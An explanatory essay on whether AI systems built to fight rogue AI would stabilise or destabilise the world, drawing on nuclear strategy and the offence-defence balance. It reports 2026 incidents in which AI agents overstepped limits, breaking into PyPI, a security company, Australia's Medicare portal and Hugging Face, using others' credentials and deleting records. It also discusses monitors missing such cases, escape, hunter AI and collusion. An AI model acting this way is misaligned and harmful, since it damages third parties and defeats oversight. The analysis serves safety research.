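# Would defensive AI systems stabilize or destabilize a world with rogue AI?

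## What are rogue AI, defensive AI and strategic stability?

A defensive AI system, or AI defender, is meant to detect, resist or destroy hostile AI. It might watch networks for intruders, or find and delete copies of a hostile program. The researchers who propose such systems expect that someone will eventually lose control of a very capable AI system or release one on purpose, and they doubt that human security teams could keep up with it.

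Military planners debated a similar proposal during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear missiles that the other could not stop, and each looked into building a shield. Many strategists concluded that a shield could make war more likely, because a country behind one might dare to attack, and a country facing one might build more missiles or fire its existing ones sooner. They wanted to preserve strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has much to gain from striking first or adding to its arsenal. Whether their worry applies to defensive AI systems depends partly on what those systems are for, and the term "rogue AI" is imprecise.

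### What counts as rogue AI

The term "rogue AI" usually means an AI system that acts harmfully outside human control. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) defines it more broadly, as any powerful AI that tries to carry out harmful goals, "irrespective of whether the outcomes are intended by humans". Under this definition, a system that terrorists use to attack a power grid is rogue even though it does exactly what they want. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, excludes that case by defining a rogue AI as one that operates outside human control and in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended.

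Whether people control a rogue AI matters a good deal between governments, but hardly at all to the owner of a computer under attack, who needs the same patch either way. Police can arrest a criminal gang and one state can threaten another, but when nobody directs an AI, there is no one to arrest or threaten. An uncontrolled AI is also, at least in principle, every government's enemy. Bengio's wider class includes AI that other people control, some of whom may work for a rival state, so a defensive AI built to counter that class is harder to tell from an ordinary weapon.

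Loss of control also varies in severity. Vermeer considers only the most severe cases, in which an AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. Most incidents would be much less severe. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

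### The incidents of 2026

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outsiders' computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) is the most thorough public account and covers four cases at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In each case, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill in which the player breaks into a practice machine to retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could search, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic ships with its public products.

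Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It planted a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. To do this it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to pay for the number with other people's payment credentials and with cryptocurrency, failed, and then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), adds that the package stayed online for roughly an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. Fifteen real systems installed it in that time. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to get into the security company's database.

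In the second case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, and it downloaded data and deleted records. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one firm's application, then stopped when it worked out that the firm was real. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

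Anthropic later revised its explanation of the episode. In July it put most of the blame on the faulty test environment, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the episode, editing the evidence the model saw each time. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The research model's good behaviour was also partly luck, since it kept attacking on most reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, favouring whichever interpretation of the evidence let them continue the task, and recklessness in pursuing it. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about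 30 percent of the time.

The same investigation also bears on AI defenders, because Anthropic checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the three cases it had studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably. But a set of AI monitors that read the model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated.

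In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, according to parliamentary documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On June 19 it tried to get non-public data from one government health agency, failed, and turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records or kept access to the server. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives a later date for the breach. It reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and not strongly protected, but was concerned that the agent had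 bypassed the protection without being asked to.

Detection was poor in both countries. The Australian government learned of the breach almost twelve weeks later, from an OpenAI email that sat unread for a day and a half. Two of the companies whose systems Claude models had entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found its cases only by searching old records. It eventually widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

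### How far this is from a self-sustaining rogue AI

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an AI that nobody could switch off would need to be able to earn money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when circumstances or security measures change. The models in the 2026 incidents showed these abilities unevenly. They adapted impressively, as the long detour to a PyPI account shows, but Mythos 5 could not raise enough money for a phone number, and it placed a small piece of malicious code on 15 machines rather than a copy of itself. Anthropic found no model coordinating with others, hiding its tracks or pursuing a goal beyond its exercise, and the attack ended when the exercise did.

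OpenAI's models went further in an episode that the company disclosed in July. They broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Claude models had not needed such a flaw because their way out was already open. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the OpenAI episode to distinguish between types of rogue activity. Breaking in and breaking out have both happened, but full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside were still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October.

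AI systems are getting closer to being able to go rogue. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. By May, experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had shown that freely downloadable models could break into weakly defended machines and copy themselves there. A runaway frontier model would still have to steal or rebuild its own weights, the huge file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and would probably need specialised hardware to run them. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether four leading companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge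 or permission. It found that small rogue deployments were plausible but that they could not withstand a serious effort to shut them down, though METR expected them to become much harder to shut down within months.

Forecasts still differ sharply. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. It also quotes the computer scientist Vishal Misra, who thinks that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside badly secured test environments. Misra is more convincing on motive, because every agent in these cases was working on something a person had given it. This makes persistence somewhat less worrying, since an agent tied to a task has no reason to keep running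 after the task ends. But software that breaks into a health department to finish a spending report needs to be stopped whatever its goals are.

### Bengio's Plan B

Governments can try to prevent dangerous AI by regulating developers and by pursuing non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands by controlling chips, model weights and access. Bengio favours regulation, but his 2023 essay expects it to have gaps. Some countries will have weak rules or none, and companies and armed forces will cut corners when they compete. Terrorists and organised criminals will ignore the rules, and other people will break them through carelessness. The rules may also come too late or miss the point, because nobody yet knows how best to assess the risks. Bengio argues that even a tiny probability is too much when the possible loss includes human extinction, so humanity "needs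 a Plan B" for when a rogue AI exists anyway.

His Plan B is to use AI to defend against rogue AI. He reasons that if the enemy is smarter than people, it makes sense to enlist AI that is at least as capable. An attacker would probably build on the latest published research, so the developers of defensive AI would have to stay ahead of that research and keep their methods secret. He would give the work to a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies.

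The events of 2026 support the first half of this argument better than the second. Rules failed even at two of the best-funded developers in the world, whose agents got out during research and safety testing and entered Medicare and PyPI. But the Claude models mostly got in by basic means, such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. Hardening, which means making targets more difficult to attack without acting against the attacker, would have stopped much of that, and it does not obviously require a machine smarter than the intruder. How far hardening can go depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. The demand for equal capability is easier to accept in the later and worse case Bengio has in mind, where millions of computer viruses are coordinated in a way that no human team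 could devise.

He acknowledges that a defender could itself go rogue, or that someone could seize it, because nobody knows how to build an AI system that is guaranteed to be safe. His premise that even a tiny chance of catastrophe from a hostile AI is unacceptable also applies to the defender.

Other governments might mistake a defensive AI project for a threat. The *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), submitted to an American advisory committee, recommends classified research on countermeasures within a coalition of like-minded countries. It also recommends immediate talks with China on shared principles, including a commitment not to use powerful AI in military attacks. These recommendations are in tension, because Chinese officials would see a secret project to build the most capable AI in the world, in close contact with their rivals' security services, and would have to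 take its purpose on trust. Vermeer gives a starker example. One last resort he examines is detonating nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys the electronics a rogue AI depends on. Without convincing advance notice, he writes, this "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike".

### The vocabulary of strategic stability

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attack meant to prevent or severely limit the victim's retaliation. In the early 1950s, the American nuclear force was mostly bombers at a few air bases, and a surprise Soviet raid that destroyed them on the ground would have been a first strike. A second-strike force is the weapons that would survive such an attack and could still be used to retaliate. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine hidden at sea at all times since 1969 so that it always has a second-strike force.

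Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis. Missiles with many warheads in fixed silos undermine it. The American Peacekeeper carried up to ten warheads, and an enemy could hope to destroy all of them with one or two of its own. In a crisis, this gave the enemy a reason to strike early and the Americans a reason to launch before it did.

Arms-race stability means that, in the years between crises, neither side has reason to build more weapons in response to the other's forces. The United States and the Soviet Union lacked it around 1960. Many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States ordered hundreds of its own. The Soviet lead turned out not to exist, and the Soviet Union then spent much of the decade catching up.

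The security dilemma is behind many such races. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond, and all of them can end up closer to war even if none wants it. In the late 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union began replacing old missiles aimed at Western Europe with a more accurate type, the SS-20. NATO felt more exposed and in 1983 began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet leaders feared could reach their command posts within minutes.

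An AI defender can work and still raise total risk, depending on how rivals and attackers respond to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over some period a country faces a 4 percent chance of catastrophe from rogue AI and a 2 percent chance of catastrophic war with a rival, or about 6 percent in all. A defender that halves the first risk brings the total down to about 4 percent. If the defender alarms the rival and war becomes twice as likely, the total returns to about 6 percent. If attackers also learn to get around the defender, so that it removes only a quarter of the rogue-AI risk, the total is about 7 percent, and the country would have been safer without it. The rival might instead copy the defender to protect its own networks. A rogue AI would then have fewer places to hide, and both countries could be safer.

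## How would an AI built to fight a rogue AI work?

The mildest form of defence is hardening, much of which needs no AI. Researchers disagree about whether it could withstand a machine far smarter than people. *Option control* considers the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can keep such a machine from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. If that hypothesis is correct, hardening can only delay the machine.

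Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more hopeful in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, because some limits apply to any intelligence. They imagine an AI trying to read a message between two people, who move their keys offline when the AI learns to find stored ones and switch to stronger codes when it gets better at breaking them. Eventually they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Any message of that length could then have produced the intercepted text, so even a more intelligent AI couldn't work out from the text which one was sent.

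An AI could still try to talk someone into handing over the key, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater would require several people to act together. If the AI had a one-in-five chance of persuading any one keyholder, its chance of persuading three who decide independently would be 0.8 percent, and anyone who refused could raise the alarm. The chance would be higher if they didn't decide independently, and an argument that convinces one engineer may well convince her colleagues too.

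Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes extending hardening to machinery. Hardware would prevent autonomous systems from acting without cryptographic permission, and people would keep a physical means of shutting down energy infrastructure. He hopes these measures would make some otherwise irreversible losses of control reversible, though at great cost. The work is slow, however, and has to be repeated at every water utility and hospital. Keeping a machine off the internet doesn't always protect it, either. The Stuxnet worm reached Iran's uranium centrifuges, which had no internet connection.

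### Watching one's own network

Even hardened systems need a way to detect intruders. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes AI models that learn what normal activity looks like, flag departures from it and respond before a person has read the alert. Banks already catch fraudulent payments this way within milliseconds. On a power grid, a model could detect unexpected code running at a substation. In a laboratory that makes DNA to order, it could halt production when a requested sequence contains a toxin gene.

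Detection may get harder as attackers adopt AI. Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, in *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, expect defenders to become less able to spot AI agents than traditional attacks. Investigators are adopting AI as well. Hugging Face used language models to sort and analyse the evidence after OpenAI's models got into its servers, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026). But *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) points out that an AI investigator can misdirect the repairs if it blames the wrong cause.

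Mistakes matter more when the defender acts on its own conclusions. A monitor that judged a million events a day and misjudged one in 10,000 would make 100 mistakes daily. That might be tolerable if each mistake delayed a payment, but not if each one disconnected a hospital. Developers usually train autonomous defenders in a simulated contest, where a "red" agent tries to break into a network and a "blue" agent tries to detect it and repair the damage. A blue agent rewarded only for keeping intruders out could score well by disconnecting everyone. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) addresses this problem by adjusting a trained agent's choices, without retraining it, to better match the owner's priorities, including keeping the network available. It also notes that the alignment of such agents has received little attention.

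Gruetzemacher would let machines act alone mainly in accidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another in a worsening spiral. For these, he wants circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. Against an AI that is deliberately resisting control, he prefers planned, escalating steps that people authorise, because the AI will adapt to whatever the defenders do. Current law does not settle who may let a machine act alone. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* finds that existing rules are written for human decision-makers and lack safeguards for automatic measures whose effects cross borders.

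### Scientist AI

One way to supervise a powerful AI is to have another AI check its actions before they take effect, but the checker must itself be trustworthy. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI for this role in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They describe an agent as having intelligence, goals of its own and the means to act on them. Scientist AI would have only the intelligence. It would develop theories that explain its data and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

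Suppose a security agent is about to disconnect a server, and one of its safety rules forbids harm to patients. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the disconnection violates at least one plausible meaning of that rule. If the probability exceeded a set limit, Scientist AI would block the action. The owner could then fall back on a simpler system or ask a person.

The checker might itself have a hidden agenda. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid this. It would learn from data that distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it explains what people write instead of imitating them. Its training would never reward it for the consequences of its answers. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors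 should be very rare among all the possible ones, and nothing in the training would favour them. Under those assumptions, the paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

The 2026 design also has a more exact blocking rule. It divides the odds of harm if the system acts by the odds if it holds back, and blocks the action if the ratio is too high. An action that raised the probability of harm from 1 to 5 percent would have a ratio of about five.

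The proof covers less than a defender would need. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the predictor. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes building such agents as a direction of its current research. The crucial step of sorting claims from facts also has no finished method, only a list of requirements.

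Scientist AI also has a more basic limit as a defence against rogue AI, because it can block only the actions that pass through it. An AI running on stolen computers would not send its plans to Scientist AI for approval. Scientist AI could help keep an organisation's own agents from going rogue, or check the actions of an AI sent to fight a rogue one, but something else would have to fight the rogue AI. The 2025 paper concedes that a safe, agentic superintelligence "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system", and leaves open whether anyone can build one.

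### Three last resorts

In a November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer considered what to do once all these defences have failed. He examined an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools, because each might work globally and the United States might be able to use it at short notice without other countries' help. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

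By Vermeer's rough estimate, one nuclear detonation in space would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take about 150 detonations. Four assumptions would have to hold:

- The pulse would disable the electronics that matter. Ordinary buildings block much of it, large computing centres may block more, and nobody can find out how much without setting one off.
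- The United States would have enough suitable warheads, and missiles to deliver them.
- The AI would suffer more than humanity. If it had backups or shielded robots, it might recover while people had lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight it.
- Other nuclear powers would not mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a global attack.

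An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. One method would halt the exchange of routing information between the biggest network companies. The American government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, though most are probably abroad, and the method would fail if the AI could arrange its own routes. Another method would disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This looks more feasible, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of these addresses would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it infeasible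 with today's infrastructure. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

The AI tools come in two types. "Digital vermin", an idea that Vermeer credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power to keep it from the rogue AI. They would need to be good at hacking and able to change themselves faster than the rogue could destroy them. Ideally they would also have a kill switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the rogue might find and use it. "Hunter/killer AI" would track the rogue to the machines it occupied and delete it. It would need similar hacking skills and the ability to beat an adaptable opponent, and it would have to stay under human control or share human aims.

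Vermeer classes both as tool AI, meaning narrow systems with little or no agency. The label fits poorly with programs that spread by themselves and rewrite their own code, and the vermin in particular sound much like the rogue AI they are supposed to fight.

He concludes that existing technical tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, though AI tools look relatively more promising than the other two options. He also concludes that countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis so that local and national responses can be faster, and that the lack of good remedies makes preventing such a crisis more important.

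The first conclusion depends heavily on how late the defenders start. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, sorts responses to a hostile AI into three classes. He puts "countermeasure AI deployment" in the mildest class, along with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. Shutting down networks is in the second class, and shutting down power is in the third. A hunter would have a far easier job against an intruder on 15 machines than against millions of copies. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating it, because dormant copies could revive once people reconnected their networks. A hunter could be useful at that stage, after the rogue had been contained.

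### Free enough to win, too free to control

Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements for hunter/killer AI may be incompatible. A rogue AI can try anything at any moment. A hunter that has to ask permission, stay off certain machines or submit its plans to a guardrail will be slower and more predictable. If its makers remove those restrictions so that it can compete, they will have released a second AI skilled at breaking into computers, spreading and surviving attempts to delete it.

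Developers would naturally start from current models to build a hunter, and those models give little reason to dismiss this problem. Even Anthropic's newer models sometimes took severely harmful actions in the replay of the PyPI incident. Scientific American reported that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions on the open internet during a cybersecurity challenge set by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute saw signs of possible deception and had not expected such severe behaviour.

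Vermeer also replies to his own objection. The rogue would probably have to get its computing power from hacked devices while their owners tried to remove it. The hunter could have entire data centres, which might make up for its restrictions if capability depends on computing power.

This is a good reply for supervision by machines. A defender with 100 times the rogue's computing power could use four-fifths of it to run other models that check every move, and still have 20 times as much as the rogue for the fight. But more computing power wouldn't shorten the ten minutes a human official might need to approve a move. In a fast fight, people would probably have to hand the checking to something like Scientist AI, and control of the hunter would then be only as good as the checker.

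The reply also assumes that the rogue is short of computing power. A rogue that began as an unauthorised group of agents inside an AI company, the case METR studied, could be running in a data centre from the start. It might also have closed the security holes on the machines it controlled, making it hard for the hunter to get in. The defender's advantage is therefore greatest soon after an escape, while the rogue is running on scattered, poorly protected computers.

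### Five legal forms

A defender would also have to obey the law. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an analysis for the Existential Risk Observatory, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) consider defensive systems that follow their owners' intentions. They expect the law to bind these systems fairly tightly because the owners are liable for what the systems do. They describe five forms a defender could take: a security company, a police force, an army, a security service or a sovereign.

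The breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows how much the choice matters. An AI security company working for the health department could have blocked OpenAI's agent on the department's own servers, but could have done little beyond them. An AI police force has wider powers, but it can act only after someone breaks the law and only in its own country, so it couldn't have reached the agent if it was running on computers abroad. An AI army could have pursued the agent there under the laws of war, but might have started a war by doing so. An AI security service could have pursued it secretly, with a similar risk if anyone found out. The fifth form, an AI sovereign, would have taken over the functions of the state and could have done whatever the constitution allowed, but few voters would want that to protect a statistics portal.

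In reality, the simplest solution was to ask OpenAI to switch its agent off. Otto and SammyDMartin therefore distinguish cases where the attacking AI's owner agrees to stop it from cases where the owner wants it to continue or sees no danger. The law is a much greater obstacle when the owner does not agree.

The United States has since loosened the limits on private companies. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes an August 2026 presidential memorandum that orders a programme in which authorised firms carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under federal control. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents. If intelligence agencies cannot clearly connect a group to a foreign government, the firms may treat it as a legitimate target. It is doubtful whether a runaway AI that nobody controls would count as a criminal group, but a company that had built a hunter AI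 for this programme would have the means to pursue a runaway AI.

Giving a defensive AI wider permission to act again raises the problem of controlling it. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected the danger of losing control of autonomous cyberweapons. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats a lasting loss of control over such agents as a low-probability risk that deserves serious attention. Just Security recommends that operators be able to restrict or shut down any AI used in the American programme, and that they first test it on realistic practice networks.

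Otto and SammyDMartin think that obeying the law could seriously handicap a defensive AI, since a rogue AI can hack servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people. They also acknowledge that a lawful defender can have money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities. This support may be worth more than they suggest. PyPI could remove Mythos 5's malicious package quickly because it controlled its own repository. Owners who trust a defender can give it passwords, system records and permission to install repairs, whereas an intruder has to steal its access. The handicap is worst where an owner refuses to cooperate or a border limits what the defender can legally do.

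### Does losing one domain lose everything?

Defenders often rely on several imperfect layers, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Otto and SammyDMartin think the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover. They call this the "single domain theorem". Their example is an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again.

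The theorem is true almost by definition, because a domain counts as sufficient only if victory there brings takeover. It matters only if such a domain exists, and the example does not show that one does. The AI in the example has to escape, deceive a person, get control of a weapon and then make its threat work. Defenders could stop it at any of these steps. If it had a 50 percent chance at each of the four steps, and the steps were independent, it would succeed about 6 percent of the time.

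Many possible routes to disaster are a bigger problem for the defence. If ten separate plans of this kind each have the same 6 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is nearly half. A weak layer isn't necessarily fatal, but defenders have to worry about every complete route, including those nobody has thought of.

A rogue AI would also need to succeed in several domains to take over and stay in power. Vermeer describes an AI that can affect the physical world as well as computers and needs no human maintainers. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Defenders would stop it from operating at that scale if they took away any one of these, though a local version might survive. The single-domain argument therefore works against the rogue AI too, but people depend on most of the same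 infrastructure.

Mass killing is easier than takeover. An AI that did not care about its own survival, or one working for terrorists, might need only a sufficiently deadly pathogen. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest that such a weapon could plausibly be enough by itself, and they judge that biology strongly favours the attacker. The theorem applies strongly here. Screening DNA orders would help more than a hunter that deletes programs from computers, which would act too late.

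*Multipolar civilisation* objects more broadly that a world with many powers can be stable if attacking is against each one's interests, even when an attack could succeed. But this is less reassuring about a rogue AI than about a government. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that an AI expecting deletion might gamble on a small chance of success because it would have little to lose.

### When defender and attacker are alike

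Layers provide much less protection if they share a weakness. In the four-step example, the attacker's chance of success was 6 percent only because the layers failed independently. If a single trick could defeat all four layers and had a 50 percent chance of working, the attacker would succeed half the time.

Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they use similar data and methods, so a defender could easily have the same blind spots as the AI it is fighting. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors, for example, accepted Mythos 5's mistake about the simulation. Scientist AI is partly a response to this kind of problem. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept existing language models as guardrails for now, but would eventually replace them with a system trained from scratch, because a model that learned to imitate people might also have picked up humanlike drives.

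An escaped AI with a copy of the defender's underlying model could also practise against that copy until it found an approach that worked. Likewise, a company whose model escapes still has the original and can study how it behaves under pressure, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The company's advantage would fade if the escaped copy changed itself or if the attacker came from another developer.

Similar systems might even cooperate. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest cutting or guarding the communication lines between AIs, or designing systems that resist collusion. Both would be hard to do with a hunter, which has to enter the same computers as its target. It would be safer to combine models from different developers with simple non-AI controls, such as a switch that cuts a machine's network connection. Some of these models might be weaker than the best one available, but an attacker would have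 to find more than one flaw.

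## Do today's AI tools help defenders more than attackers?

Most of the public evidence on whether today's AI tools favour defenders comes from cybersecurity, where AI is making software flaws much easier to find. Attackers and defenders can use the same models. By late 2026, AI had helped organisations that can repair their own software quickly, but it had probably made things worse for those that can't, because defenders now discover flaws much faster than they fix them.

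### Measuring the balance

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann measure the offence-defence balance by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces defending it. If an attacker had to spend $20 million to overcome defences that cost $10 million, the ratio would be two to one. The same measure works for computers if we replace taking territory with breaking into a network.

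Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance can change when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can walk around it, so doubling its length makes it far more than twice as effective. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

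The answer also depends on what counts as success. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings, including how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do and how much influence a state gains over others by being able to attack. It concludes that an overall verdict is probably not very useful, and that people should try to tilt the balance towards defence whichever side it favours now. This is good advice about cyber conflict as a whole, but some narrower questions have useful answers. For example, Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how many usable flaws an attacker can expect to find in a piece of software.

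### A program with 100 flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D of them. As long as neither side runs out of flaws to find, the expected number of zero-days is:

A × (N − D) / N

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed, so the formula counts how many of the attacker's discoveries still work. Suppose that the program has 100 flaws, each unit of effort finds one, and both sides make the same effort:

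| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 99 | 1% | about 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When effort is low, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so extra effort mostly helps the attacker. Beyond the halfway point, the attacker keeps finding flaws that the defender has already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where an attacker can exploit gaps in a thinly held front until the defender has enough troops to hold all of it.

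Defence wins in the long run, but only when the search for flaws is nearly complete. When each side has found 90 of the 100 flaws, the attacker still has nine zero-days and may need only one. To find just one, an attacker would need about 10 units of effort against the defender's 90.

The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If both sides used the same AI model and it tended to find the same flaws first, the defender would do better than the table shows. New code helps the attacker, because the defender has to find flaws faster than programmers create them. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

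*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes almost the reverse pattern. In its model, attackers can use AI both to strengthen their own attacks and to weaken the defender's AI. Weakening it gains them more as the defender buys more AI, so a defender that starts with an advantage can lose it. Which model fits better probably depends on what the defender buys. Attackers can study an AI monitor and learn to fool it, but even more capable attackers can't exploit a flaw that has been fixed.

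Lessons from missile defence may not apply to repairing software, even if they apply to AI systems that have to chase a moving opponent. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If every interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, two out of ten missiles would get through on average, or 20 out of 100. Adding missiles and interceptors keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors packed densely enough to stop every missile would get in one another's way. A correct software patch, by contrast, works every time on every copy of the program.

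### Proving that flaws are absent

Finding 99 of a program's 100 flaws by searching is very hard. A mathematical proof can rule out a whole type of flaw at once, but experts used to need years to write one for a real program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of freely available code that other programs reuse.

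Anthropic and its partner, the company Theorem, started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. They converted each test into a mathematical statement that the program would finish normally on every input up to a certain size, and Claude then wrote a proof. A separate program checked each step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

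The guarantees for the "123 secure libraries" cover only 239 ways into the code and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Most servers and personal computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof covering the behaviour of a complete x86 program on Linux. The companies behind the proof believe it is the first of its kind to be published.

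People also have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that this is becoming the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce, because a checked proof applies only to the model and specification it was written for. A hospital's program could be proven never to crash and still show one patient another patient's records.

### A head start for defenders

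Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic finished in early 2026, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April. The project gave early access to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. While testing the project's Claude model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

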